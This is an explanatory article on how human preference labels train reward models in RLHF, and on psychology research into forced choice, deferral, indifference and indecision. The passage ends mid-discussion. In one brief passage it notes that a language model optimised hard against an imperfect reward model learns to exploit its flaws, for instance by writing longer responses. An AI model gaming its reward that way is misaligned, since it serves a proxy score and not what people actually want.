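# Forced choice, deferral and the noise in human preference labels

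## How comparison labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their output. People called annotators compare responses, and each recorded judgement that one response is better than another is a preference label. A developer uses many thousands of these labels to build a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Developers use this method because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can read two answers and say which one they prefer.

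Annotators often have to pick one of the responses they are shown, which makes the task a forced choice. This can be awkward when, for example, one response is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but slightly wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people put off hard choices when the task lets them, and what they do when it doesn't. Their subjects were mostly shoppers and laboratory volunteers, so it is uncertain how much of this research applies to annotators. That depends partly on what happens to a label after it is given.

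### Collecting the labels

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank responses by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same responses, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer fits a reward model to the resulting rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

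*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. The team took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two language models from a pool of 17 respond to each. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of responses, chose a grade and wrote a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and the released dataset contains 40,476 comparisons.

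Those comparisons had passed a filter. For each pair, the researchers kept the three grades closest to one another. They discarded the pair if those grades were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. They report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute it partly to the filter. We can therefore infer little from this figure about the pairs that divided people most.

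Preference labels now come from language models as well as people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without preference labels because a program can check the answer.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a score. To connect scores with labels, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It sets the log-odds of preferring A to B equal to the difference between their scores. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the scores:

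P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so A should score 1.10 higher than B. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% preference for A gives 2.20. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 5.10 and 4.00 are equivalent to 1.10 and 0.

Training looks for scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each label, the model pays a penalty, or loss:

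loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

In the example, a difference of 1.10 gives a loss of 0.29 on each of the 75 labels that favour A and 1.39 on each of the 25 that favour B. The average loss is 0.56, the lowest that any difference can give. Equal scores would give an average of 0.69, and an overconfident difference of 3 would give 0.80. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

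Few pairs receive 100 labels. Most get a handful, so the reward model has to estimate the scores from what it has learned about similar responses. It can also memorise its training data. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the language model of the same name, reports that a reward model's performance collapsed when it was trained on the same data a second time, and Lambert says a single pass is the most common practice.

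The trained reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Cohere, like most developers, subtracts from the score a penalty proportional to how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. This is because the score only approximates what people want, and optimising hard for it produces responses that score well but that people don't want. If the reward model has learned from the labels to overrate long responses, for example, the language model will learn to write long responses.

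Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known way to do this, applies the same kind of logistic loss to the language model's own probabilities, so faults in the labels affect this method too.

### What the fit takes for granted

The formula simplifies judgement by assuming that a response to a given prompt has one stable score, whoever is judging and whenever they judge. Real annotators are less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. A person who picked a given response with probability 0.8 each time, independently, would agree with herself at the same rate. The sample is small, but it directly measures how consistently people give preference labels.

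Giving each response a single score also forces preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model also fixes how strong that third preference must be. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two score differences add up to 2.20, so 90% must prefer A to C. Single scores can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference in the cycle is 75% and each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which implies a 50% preference in every pair.

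The model also assumes that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses shown with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption among the model's limitations. It matters most when annotators see several responses at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, all made with the other responses in view.

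Finally, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of an unexpected label depends only on the difference in scores. The repeat test just described gives some support for this, because "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. But comparisons can be difficult for different reasons. Annotators will split evenly over two nearly identical paragraphs, and they may also split evenly over a pair in which one response is far more accurate and the other far kinder. The second pair involves decision conflict, the difficulty of choosing when each option is better in some respect. The model gives both pairs a score difference of zero.

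Reward models can still be useful despite these assumptions. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on their filtered labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test of such models, about ten points above the previous best. But the assumptions determine in advance how the fit treats any label that breaks them.

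### Random noise and systematic bias

The effect of label errors depends on whether they consistently favour one kind of response. Random noise favours neither response and averages out over many labels, but systematic bias favours one kind and remains however many labels the developer collects.

Suppose annotators must choose between two equally good responses, one longer than the other. If they pick at random, 100 labels might by chance split 55 to 45 for the longer response, giving a fitted reward difference of 0.20. With 10,000 labels, the typical deviation from an even split shrinks from five percentage points to half a point, and the fitted difference nearly vanishes. If annotators who cannot decide instead pick the longer response 60% of the time, the fitted difference settles at 0.41, and collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

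Random noise shrinks the reward difference between two responses when people have a real preference. If a fifth of the labels in the 75% example were coin flips, the observed share would fall to 70% and the difference from 1.10 to 0.85. The preferred response would still score higher, whereas a strong enough bias can reverse the order.

Good design can sometimes turn bias into noise. Annotators may favour whichever response appears on the left, so Cohere randomly shuffles the order when people compare its models, and each model then benefits equally often. In NVIDIA's data, the average grade was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so any bias towards one side was slight. Shuffling can't remove a bias towards longer responses, because a response is the same length on either side. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases in preference data, along with formatting habits, flattery of the user and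 undue weight on a response's opening words.

### What annotators may answer

The simplest format has two buttons, one for each response. Many pipelines add grades of preference. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which concerns screen designs rather than chat responses, gave people four options, from much preferring one design to much preferring the other, with no neutral point. NVIDIA's scale has six grades and no tie. Grades soften the forced choice by letting an undecided annotator answer "slightly better", but the annotator must still pick a side.

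Grades also depend on who is grading. In three of NVIDIA's four subsets, the combined grades clustered around "better", but in the multilingual subset, whose annotators came from a different contractor, they clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractor for the other three subsets may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, though they also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

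A scale with an odd number of grades can include a tie in the middle. Cohere's evaluators use a five-grade scale on which either response can be "much better" or "slightly better", and the middle grade is "Tie". Cohere uses this scale to compare finished models. For much of its training data, it asks annotators to rate each response separately and derives the preference from the two ratings.

A single middle button still gives the same label to two excellent responses and two bad ones. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), annotators choose "Tie" when both responses are of similarly high quality and "Both Fail" when neither is adequate. NVIDIA's annotators can also mark that neither response is valid. None of these formats has an option for annotators who find both responses good in different ways and cannot weigh one against the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*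 (2026) recommends adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, which these annotators could choose.

### What happens to ties before training

Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce grades to a chosen and a rejected response. When training Llama 2, Meta used the strength of preference by requiring a larger score difference for stronger preferences. It dropped this requirement in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

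Developers usually discard ties when they prepare data for a reward model. Cohere excludes them when it builds preference pairs from ratings. Wang and colleagues release the pairs whose grades average zero but leave them out of reward-model training, and they remove any pair for which even one annotator judged both responses invalid. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) began with 3,600 comparisons of answers to legal questions and kept 1,220 after discarding ties. A fixed rule made those comparisons, so the proportion of ties doesn't show how often people would call one.

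Some methods keep ties. Cohere trains its reward model with a target probability of 0.5 for certain carefully checked ties, which pulls the two scores together, and a target of 0.999 for clear preferences from the same source. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare language models, has counted a tie as both a win and a loss when computing its rankings. Both methods treat a tie as indifference, a judgement that the two options are equally good.

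Under forced choice, annotators cannot record a tie, so there are no ties to discard or reinterpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists forced choice among the ways labelling can fail, because the answer of an annotator who is unsure but must respond may not reflect a preference at all. That answer looks like any other in the dataset and has the same weight in the loss.

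## Whether difficult trade-offs make people put off choosing

Knowing which comparisons leave annotators undecided would help developers tell which forced-choice labels to distrust. Psychologists have argued that decision conflict makes people more likely to put off a choice when they can. If so, annotators' labels should be less reliable when each response has its own advantage than when one is plainly better.

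The best-known evidence that difficult trade-offs make people put off choosing dates from 1992, and marketing researchers built on it for decades. In 2023 a much larger set of experiments cast doubt on the original findings. Participants in all this research were choosing things like stereos, flats and pension plans, and most of the choices were hypothetical.

### Three meanings of conflict

Researchers have used the word "conflict" for at least three things, and one pair of flats can illustrate all of them. Flat A costs $800 a month and is 30 minutes from the city hospital. Flat B costs $900 and is 10 minutes away. Each flat is better in one respect, so anyone who cares about both rent and distance faces a trade-off. If the landlord cut the rent on B to $750, B would dominate A, being both cheaper and closer, and the trade-off would disappear.

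Conflict can also mean that the options are close in overall value, which depends on the tenant as well as the flats. Ana works at the hospital and would pay about $100 a month to save 20 minutes each way, so she finds the two flats about equally good. Ben works from home and cares little about the distance. He faces the same trade-off as Ana, but A is clearly better for him, so he takes it straight away. Options can also be close without any trade-off, as when two identical flats differ in rent by a dollar.

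Finally, conflict can mean that giving something up is unpleasant. Carla's son needs treatment at the hospital twice a week, and she can barely afford $800. She may be sure that B is the better choice and still hate signing the lease, because the extra $100 has to come out of the food budget.

*Indecision Modeling* (2020) turns psychologists' and philosophers' explanations of indecision into mathematical models. It too treats trade-offs and small differences in value as separate reasons for indecision, and it adds one unrelated to conflict, that neither option may be good enough. An experimenter cannot tell these reasons apart just by counting how many people put off a choice. The experiment has to be designed to separate them, but many designs change several at once.

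### When a second option makes people wait

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they wanted a CD player and were passing a shop with a one-day clearance sale. One group could buy a popular Sony for $99, well below its list price, or wait until they had learned more about other models, and 34% chose to wait. A second group could also buy a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, again well below list price. In this group, 46% waited and the rest split evenly between the two players. A third group could buy the Sony, buy an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, or wait. Only 24% of this group waited, while 73% bought the Sony and 3% the Aiwa.

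The rise from 34% to 46% in the share who waited conflicts with value maximisation, the principle that people give each option a value and take the option with the highest one. About two thirds of the first group valued the Sony above waiting, and if the groups had similar tastes, so did about two thirds of the students who saw both good players. Some of these students might prefer the better Aiwa to the Sony, but they have no reason to wait, since they can still buy the Sony. Some who would otherwise have waited might buy the Aiwa. The share who wait should therefore stay the same or fall. This remains true if the values vary randomly from person to person or from moment to moment, as long as an option's value doesn't depend on what the shop displays beside it. For the same reason, adding an inferior Aiwa should not have raised the Sony's share from 66% to 73%.

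In another of their experiments, students started with two options and could pay to add another, drawn at random from a list they had already seen. Some chose between a 65% chance of winning $15 and a 30% chance of winning $35. Others chose between the same $15 gamble and a 65% chance of winning $14, which is worse because the odds are the same and the prize is smaller. Across this problem and a similar one about flats, 64% of students asked for another option when the pair involved a trade-off, compared with 40% when one option was clearly better.

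A value maximiser could behave like the CD buyers if a second good player at a good price suggested that other shops had bargains too, making waiting more attractive. This explanation works less well for the gambles, since the students already knew what was on the list.

### Closeness rather than trade-offs

The better Aiwa introduced a trade-off between price and quality, but the even split between it and the Sony suggests that the two were also about equally attractive. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tried to find out whether the trade-off or the similar attractiveness made people wait. He argued that people put off choosing when no option is clearly the most attractive overall, however many trade-offs are involved.

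In his first study, 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some saw one attractive product. Others also saw a second product, which a separate group had rated about equally attractive and which differed from the first on two or four features. The rest saw the attractive product next to a clearly inferior one. All the students could decline to buy and instead ask for more information or look for other brands. Averaged over the four products, 41% declined when they saw one product and 52% when they saw two attractive ones, but 28% declined when the second product was inferior.

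If difficult trade-offs made people put off choosing, more people should have deferred when products differed on four features than when they differed on two. The rates were similar, with 51% declining to choose with four differences and 53% with two. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each group had only about 50 students. Even if we count every choice separately, the margin of error is consistent with an increase of about eight points. But Dhar also found an 11-point increase in deferral with products such as cameras that differed only slightly, which is difficult to explain if people were avoiding large trade-offs.

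Dhar's second study addressed the possibility that people learn something about the market from seeing a second product. All 300 students looked through the same list of five products before learning which one or two the shop had in stock. As before, more students declined to buy when the shop had two attractive products (47%) than when it had one (36%), and the fewest declined when the second product was inferior (18%).

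One result of the first study fits Dhar's explanation less well. With one product, 28% of students wanted to look for other brands and about 12% wanted more information. With two attractive products, 43% wanted to look for other brands and 9% wanted more information. The whole increase in deferral therefore came from students who wanted to look at other brands. We might instead expect someone torn between two laptops to want to know more about those two. Perhaps the students hoped a third laptop would be clearly better.

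Dhar next asked 30 students to think aloud. They put off 44% of choices between equally attractive products and 22% of choices with a clear winner. When they put off choosing between equally attractive products, they had made about as many comments in favour of one as the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average). When they chose, they had made an average of 2.6 comments favouring the product they took and 1.4 favouring the other. This doesn't show that evenly balanced thoughts caused people to put off choosing, since people who have nearly decided may start to argue for their choice.

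Dhar's fourth study gives the best evidence that closeness matters, because everyone saw the same pairs of products. Half the students first rated how much each feature of each product made them want to buy it. This made the two products seem closer in attractiveness, and deferral rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Rating every feature may also have drawn attention to the trade-offs. Dhar replied that deferral was related to how close in attractiveness the students found the products, not to how similar they found them. But similarity ratings are a poor measure of how difficult a trade-off feels, because two products can look very different and still be easy to choose between.

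In a later study, Dhar let people practise trading features off against money before they chose. How close the options were then had less effect on whether people deferred. This is one reason to be careful about applying any of these results to annotators, who may compare hundreds of pairs.

### Painful trade-offs

*Choosing to Avoid* (Luce, 1998) examines Carla's difficulty. Its typical case is a car buyer deciding how much safety to give up for other benefits. Luce proposed that people cope with the distress of such choices by taking an option that lets them avoid the trade-off, such as keeping what they already have.

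Luce ran two experiments on whether difficult trade-offs make people put off choosing. How much negative emotion people reported depended on what the options differed on, and they reported less when an avoidant option was available. They also chose avoidant options more often when the decision was more emotional. In one experiment, people who took the avoidant option felt better about the decision afterwards. In the other, people who felt worse at the start were more likely to take the avoidant option, and avoidance was associated with longer response times. The longer times are evidence against the idea that people avoid hard choices to save effort, since someone doing that would presumably respond quickly.

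These results are about emotion caused by the choice itself. *Attention, Attitudes and Action* (2016) found that fear from an unrelated source made people less likely to defer, so bad feelings don't generally make people put off decisions. Most comparisons of chatbot responses are also much less painful than a choice about safety. Exceptions might include comparisons of answers about suicide or abuse, where either choice can feel like an endorsement.

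### Forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, tested whether people defer more when they see two options with a trade-off instead of a single option, when they see a trade-off instead of a dominant option, and when the trade-off is difficult instead of easy. They re-examined published data on these three effects and ran 40 new experiments with a total of 26,703 participants. Some were direct replications, which repeat an earlier experiment as closely as possible, and others were conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a new way.

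The three researchers concluded that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be replicated, and that more research is needed to establish a robust link between experimental manipulations of conflict and deferral. One of the three, Simonson, had ties to the earlier research. He had been one of Dhar's dissertation supervisors and had written a paper on choice with Shafir and Tversky in 1993.

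The new experiments deserve a lot of weight because they are large. Suppose that adding a rival product really does increase waiting from 34% to 46%. An experiment with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The new experiments averaged 668 participants, and an experiment of that size with two equal groups would find the difference about nine times out of ten. If an effect that large were general, it should have been easy to see.

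Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 people in each group, a difference must be about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant, so researchers who mainly publish significant results will publish mostly large differences, whatever the true effect is. Dhar partly avoided this problem by combining four products. But the overall test in his first study appears to treat each student's four choices as independent, and they may not have been, because a student who declines to buy one product may be more likely to decline the others.

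Other researchers have found the opposite of the original effect. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, asked 603 American internet users to imagine looking for a flat. Some saw one flat for $780 a month, and others could also choose a slightly better located one for $820. Tversky and Shafir had found that adding a second flat in a similar problem made people more likely to wait, but here it reduced the share who chose to wait from 68% to 47%. In another experiment with 607 people, the researchers raised the price of the second flat to $840 to increase the conflict, and adding it still reduced waiting.

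| Experiment | Waited or declined: one option | Two options with a trade-off | Two options, one clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, CD players | 34% | 46% | 24% |
| Dhar, study 1 | 41% | 52% | 28% |
| Dhar, study 2 | 36% | 47% | 18% |
| Krijnen and colleagues, experiment 5 | 68% | 47% | not tested |
| Krijnen and colleagues, experiment 6 | 67% | 55% | not tested |

Value maximisation easily explains why fewer people waited, because some who didn't want the $780 flat may have liked the other one enough to rent it. People may also be reluctant to take the only option they have seen, which the marketing researcher Daniel Mochon calls single-option aversion. If so, experiments that compare one option with two are a poor test of conflict, because adding an option both creates a trade-off and gives people something to compare. Comparing choices that involve a trade-off with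 choices that include a dominant option avoids this problem, but Evangelidis and colleagues questioned the result of that comparison as well.

A medical version of the effect has also failed to replicate. In 1995 Redelmeier and Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip pain who was due to see a surgeon. When the doctors could also try one drug, 47% did so, but when they could try either of two drugs, only 28% chose one. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave an updated version of this case to 402 American doctors. This time 57.5% chose a drug when there was one and 67.8% when there were two. In a new case about back pain, extra alternatives raised the share of doctors who moved away from an opioid, from 30.5% to 56.4%. Keeping to an existing plan isn't quite the same as putting off a decision,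 but the 1995 experiment was part of the evidence for the effect.

These failures may mean that the original effects were largely due to chance and selective publication. Or the effects may be real but depend on particular products, prices or participants that nobody has yet identified. A third possibility is that feeling torn does make people defer, but experimenters can't reliably produce that feeling by changing the options on a page. Evangelidis and colleagues' conclusion is about experimental manipulations, so it doesn't rule this out. Evidence-accumulation models, such as the one in *The dynamics of deferred decision* (2016), can reproduce the original pattern, but that doesn't show the pattern is real.

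This means that developers cannot assume that a trade-off between two responses makes an annotator more likely to want to abstain, and would have to measure whether it does.

### People still defer, some much more than others

In the replications, many people put off choosing when they could. In their last experiment, Krijnen and colleagues described two flats, one of which was both cheaper and better located. Only 3 of 300 participants chose the worse flat, so nearly everyone seems to have noticed which was better, yet 43% preferred to wait. In the earlier experiment with the same two prices, where each flat had an advantage, a similar 47% waited, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough. The researchers point out that people may defer more often when the experimenter explicitly offers that option, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often people defer in everyday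 life.

People also differ a great deal in how often they defer. Su (2023), in *Decide To Defer*, divided 45 participants into 28 who put off fewer than about 20% of their choices and 17 who put off more. Participants deferred more often earlier in the experiment. They also deferred more often when the options were similar, which fits Dhar's view. But the strongest predictor was the average value of the options, and people mostly deferred when they didn't much like any of them.

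If annotators are like this, they would use an option to abstain mainly on pairs of bad responses, and some would use it far more than others. The remaining labels would then come disproportionately from people who rarely abstain. The replications give no reason to doubt either possibility, since neither depends on trade-offs.

### Time pressure and importance

Annotators often have little time for each comparison, especially if they are paid by the comparison. In 1999 Dhar and Stephen Nowlis reported that shoppers under time pressure put off fewer choices when the options were hard to choose between, but not when one was clearly better. They suggested that people in a hurry compare options in simpler ways, so they notice less of the conflict. However, *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* (2020) cites other research in which time pressure made people avoid decisions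 more. Dhar and Nowlis's explanation also relies on the link between conflict and deferral, which the replications have since called into question.

If time pressure does reduce deferral, it may be because people in a hurry settle for the first difference they notice, not because they are surer of what they want. For chatbot responses, that difference could easily be length or formatting, so annotators under time pressure might abstain less and give more biased labels. The deferral experiments didn't test this.

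The evidence on importance is more consistent. Krijnen and colleagues tested in seven experiments whether people put off decisions simply because they seem important. In the first, participants imagined a letter from their employer offering a pension plan. When the decision would affect 80% of their retirement income, 87% put it off, compared with 69% when it would affect 3%. The difference remained, at 79% against 65%, when the researchers told people they could change plans or leave at any time.

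It might be sensible to spend longer on an important decision, because there is more to gain from finding a better option. To rule out this explanation, the researchers described a choice between three career courses and told participants that there were no other courses and no more information. Participants could enrol now or next month. When the choice had a large effect on their career, 25% waited, compared with 13% when it had almost none. Among participants who would lose a $20 discount by waiting, the figures were 22% and 11%. Waiting could still have been of some use, since participants could spend the month thinking.

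Participants put off choosing a flat more often when they were renting for two years than for two months, whether they saw one flat or two. The difference was 17 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other. When one flat dominated the other, the difference was only six points and not statistically significant. Krijnen and colleagues concluded that a decision's importance does not increase deferral when there is an obvious best choice. That is plausible, but with 300 participants the true difference could have been as large as in the earlier experiments.

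A single preference label has almost no effect on the annotator who gives it, so the importance of the choice may matter less in annotation than it does for pensions. But developers can make the task seem more or less important through their instructions, for example by telling annotators that their answers will shape a system used by millions of people. Such a message might lead annotators to abstain more often if they're allowed to, even on pairs they could have judged well. If they have to choose, it might make them more careful, or just less comfortable with their answer.

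## What a withheld choice can mean: indifference, indecision or no opinion

An annotator's tie or skipped pair could mean that the two responses are equally good, but it could also mean three other things, and developers should treat each differently.

### Four reasons not to choose

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot the opening chapters of her first novel and asks whether to send them to literary agents. One response candidly predicts that most agents will stop reading within ten pages and explains why. The other kindly praises her dialogue and encourages her to keep writing. An annotator, Tom, declines to say which is better.

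Tom may think the two responses are equally good, which is indifference. He may be unable to rank them even though he doesn't think they are equally good, which is indecision. He can then see what is good about each response, but not how much kindness would make up for a given loss of candour. He may find both unacceptable, perhaps because both mention a character who isn't in the chapters. Or he may have no opinion, because he never reads novels and doesn't know what agents look for.

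If Tom is indifferent, a developer can use a target probability of 0.5, as Cohere does for some ties. If he has no opinion, the developer should drop his answer and ask someone else. If he is undecided, a target of 0.5 would wrongly record that he judged the two options equal.

Finding both responses unacceptable is different, because Tom may still think one is less bad. If he had to choose, his label could reliably show which response is better. But the reward model would learn nothing from that label about how bad both responses were.

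### The small-improvement test

One way to tell indifference from indecision is to improve one of the options slightly. Tom cannot choose between the candid response, A, and the kind one, B. A+ is A with a useful sentence added, naming the scene that the novelist should cut, and Tom prefers it to A. If he thought A and B were equally good, he must also prefer A+ to B, since anything better than A is better than whatever is equal to A. If he still cannot choose between A+ and B, A and B were not equal for him.

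A reward model that gives A and B the same score cannot represent this. If the new sentence adds 0.2 to A's score, the model predicts that 55% of annotators will prefer A+ to B, even if they are all as undecided as Tom. Forced choices are a poor way to find this mistake, because it takes about 780 labels to reliably distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. The test works better if annotators can say that they cannot choose.

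If A+ beats B, the result is less informative. A and B may have been equal, or the extra sentence may have ended Tom's indecision.

The test can also mislead when people overlook small differences. Duffy and Smith (2024) point out in *The random thickness of indifference* that indifference is "thin" in standard models of random choice, meaning that even a small change in value breaks it. Indifference can also be "thick" and survive small changes. They studied this by asking people to judge the lengths of lines, a task with no trade-offs.

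Suppose Tom notices only differences of more than one point, and that A is worth 0, B is worth 0.8 and A+ is worth 1.2. He prefers A+ to A but cannot tell either apart from B, so he seems undecided even though he values everything on a single scale. Testing a second improvement avoids this mistake. If he also notices that A++ is better than A+, then A++ must be worth more than 2.2, so he should prefer it to B. In general, the values he cannot tell apart from B span at most twice his threshold, and two noticeable improvements add up to more than that.

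This reasoning assumes that Tom's threshold is the same for every comparison. He may find it harder to compare a candid response with a kind one than to compare two drafts of the same response. If so, he might not choose even A++, and it would be hard to tell whether he was undecided or just had a very wide threshold.

*Indecision Modeling*, which deals with moral choices collected to guide AI systems, lets people in its models prefer either item or express indecision. It denotes indecision with the symbol economists use for indifference. If preferences were transitive, this third response would have to mean that the items were equally valuable. The paper doesn't assume transitivity in general, so someone in its models can prefer A+ to A and be undecided between each of them and B. But the same response still covers both equal value and an inability to rank the items, so a researcher would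 need further comparisons to tell which a person meant.

### Telling the two apart from choices

Economists call preferences incomplete when a person cannot rank every pair of options. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) looked for them in a laboratory at the University of St Andrews. The options were six pairs of gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants, each pair worth £20. Subjects saw 50 menus with two, three or four of these and could pick as many as they liked from each. One group had to pick at least one option from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

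At the end, the computer selected one menu at random, and subjects received an option from it and some cash. Those who had picked some of the options now chose one to keep, and got £2.40 if it was among their earlier picks or £1.20 if it wasn't. Those who had picked everything on the menu got £2.40 and an option chosen at random. Those who had deferred now chose an option and got £2.10. An indifferent subject therefore lost nothing by picking everything, whereas someone who couldn't rank the options might pay 30p to decide later. The incentives don't separate the two perfectly, because an undecided subject might also pick everything and leave the decision to chance.

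Gerasimou compared the choices with three models. In the first, ordinary utility maximisation, people can rank all the options, with ties allowed, and pick the best. The other two allow incomplete preferences. In one, people pick an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer. Two options are equal for such a person if she always picks or rejects them together when both are available, and she is undecided between them if she never picks either when the other is available.

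In the remaining model, people pick every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Someone who is undecided between A and B will pick both from a menu of two. If A+, a slightly better version of A, joins the menu, she will pick A+ and B but drop A. Someone who finds A and B equal would drop both, since A+ is better than either. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices. It can reveal indecision but cannot establish indifference, because any choices that fit an indifferent person also fit someone who is undecided wherever she has no strict preference.

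For each subject, a computer searched every ranking of the six options, including more than 200,000 incomplete ones, for the closest match to that person's 50 decisions. If a ranking predicted that someone would pick both A and B and she picked only A, this counted as half an error. Gerasimou treated five errors or fewer as a good fit. Simulated subjects who chose at random never had fewer than about 14 errors.

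In Gerasimou's 2026 summary of the study, around 55% of subjects fitted one of the models well. Utility maximisation was the best fit for 33% of all subjects and incomplete preferences for 22%. About four fifths of the subjects whom the models fitted well were indifferent between some options. Of the 37 people who best matched the model with deferral, 30 seemed to be indifferent between some options and undecided between others.

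The 22% averages two groups with very different rates. Incomplete preferences gave the best fit for 16 of the 138 subjects who had to choose (12%) and for 44 of the 135 who could defer (33%). Subjects who had to choose couldn't follow the model with deferral, so the analysis probably missed some who had incomplete preferences. The difference therefore doesn't show that forced choice made people more decisive.

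The menus of two options are the closest to an annotator's task. Subjects who had to choose picked one option 83.8% of the time and both 16.2% of the time. Those who could defer picked one option 74.5% of the time, picked both 13.5% of the time, and deferred the remaining 12%. If the two groups had similar preferences, forcing a choice turned about three quarters of the would-be deferrals into single picks, even though subjects could have picked both. The groups took part at different times, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that a "Tie" button alone would catch most of an annotator's indecision.

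Gerasimou's classifications of individuals also warrant caution. He fitted the models separately to the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Among the 74 subjects who could defer and whose choices a model explained well, only 15 had the same best model in both halves and overall. Seventeen moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, while eight moved the other way. Some subjects may have worked out what they liked as they went along.

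Other experiments differ on how much incomplete preferences explain. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Gerasimou and three colleagues, found that for most subjects who deferred, incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. But in *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested competing explanations of why people sometimes choose a mixture of options, and found that random variation in choice explained far more observations than incomplete preferences did. Choosing between gift cards or gambles is also very different from weighing candour against kindness, and none of these experiments measured indecision in annotators.

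### Refusing both options and deciding later

Gerasimou's subjects could put off a choice but couldn't reject a whole menu. Many experiments on deferral offer a single no-choice option that covers both. Berens and Funke (2020) separated the two in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*. They asked 312 students and doctoral candidates in Germany to imagine choosing between two seminars, evening plans, internships or flats. Each participant saw eight versions of one of these situations and could choose either option, decide later or take neither.

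Participants deferred the choice in 24% of cases when they had plenty of time and in 2% when the deadline was close. They refused both options in 36% of cases when both were unattractive and in 1% when both were attractive. Deadlines had much less effect on refusal, and attractiveness had little effect on deferral.

Participants were also more satisfied after refusing both options than after deferring. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average satisfaction was 73 after refusing, 70 after choosing an option and 55 after deferring. When the options were unattractive, satisfaction was 74 after refusing them but only 59 after choosing one. People who were more indecisive tended to defer more often, but they didn't refuse more often. Refusing therefore looks more like making a decision than avoiding one.

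Missing information had a mixed effect. When both options were attractive and people had plenty of time, leaving out one detail raised deferral from 19% to 28%, as we would expect if some people were waiting until they knew enough to form a view. When the options were unattractive, leaving out the detail reduced refusal. But the detail was bad news in those cases, so leaving it out also made the options look better.

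These decisions were hypothetical, and annotators can rarely come back to a pair a month later. Still, the results suggest that a single "skip" button would mix annotators who want more time or information with those who have already judged both responses bad. Su's participants mostly deferred when they disliked the options, so some of them may have been refusing both options rather than postponing the choice.

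### Answers from people without an opinion

When annotators have to answer, developers must infer what they think from their answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart.

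Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway. A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values or likes, even if it isn't yet firm.

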